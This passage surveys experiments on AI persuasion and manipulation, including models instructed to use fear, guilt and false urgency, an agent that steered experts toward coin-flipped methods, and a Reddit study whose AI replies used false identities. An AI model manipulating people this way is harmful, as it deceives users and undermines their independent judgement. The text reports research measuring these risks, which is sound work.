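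These tests are based on experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro when it was instructed to promote one option using tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. Another third talked with the model when it had the same goal but was not told to use those tactics. The rest read cards that also favored one option, so the studies measure how much more the AI influenced people than one-sided text did.

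The AI outperformed the cards most clearly on investments and least clearly on health. Asking the AI to use manipulative tactics raised the share of replies that contained one from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy studies, but in most comparisons it did not make the AI more effective. Participants who met appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move in the AI's direction, though this is only a correlation, and the model may have used those appeals because people were resisting. Instructing a model to manipulate is a poor substitute for searching for messages that work, because the researchers chose the tactics in advance and an optimizer would drop any that failed.

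Akbulut and colleagues kept the harm low by inventing the funds, supplements and charities, and by explaining the deception afterward in a video and a text, followed by a quiz. They measured behavior by asking people to give up part of a bonus. The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window to keep them from discovering that the charities did not exist. This also stopped participants from checking the AI's claims, one of the main defenses the vigilance view relies on.

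In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis use an AI agent to evaluate an advisory program for farms. The specialists made four choices between defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which method the agent would favor each time. They chose the agent's favored method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The estimated effect of 72 percentage points means that, sampling error aside, the coin flips determined at least 72% of these choices. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant.

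The agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Both methods were reasonable, so following the agent did little harm, but participants also had little reason to resist it. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence and none suspected the coin flips. The researchers registered their analysis plan, but 17 participants had already started by then, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). This matters little if nobody had looked at the results before the plan was registered, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone had.

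OpenAI used arguments from r/ChangeMyView without posting there. As Linch describes it, models wrote replies in the forum's style, and contractors rated them against human replies. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. Two of the Zurich system's three versions reached the 98th or 99th percentile of the forum's users. The two results are not comparable, because OpenAI's comes from contractors' ratings and Zurich's comes from deltas earned by selected replies that used false identities.

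Gausen, of the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes five kinds of test: checking whether a model refuses to manipulate, having it talk to simulated users, asking experts to provoke bad behavior, studying records of real use, and running randomized trials on people. The cheap automated tests are the most common, but Gausen argues that only the trials can measure the effect on people. Experts usually search the most, trying one approach after another, but they are looking for the worst message a model will write, which may not be the most persuasive one.

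| Test on people | What the AI could do | Did it search for the strongest message? |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Follow one of two fixed sets of instructions | No |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Argue honestly for a method picked by coin flip | No |
| OpenAI's rating test | Write replies for contractors to rate | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, political conversations | Pick each reply from 12 to 20 drafts, in some conditions | To a limited extent |

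The institute's experiments with a reward model come closest to a search for the most persuasive message, but the institute looked for replies that would work best on average, not for how far any one person could be moved. Akbulut and colleagues leave tests of highly personalized techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work. Those tests would be the most informative about the worst case, but also the hardest to justify to an ethics committee.
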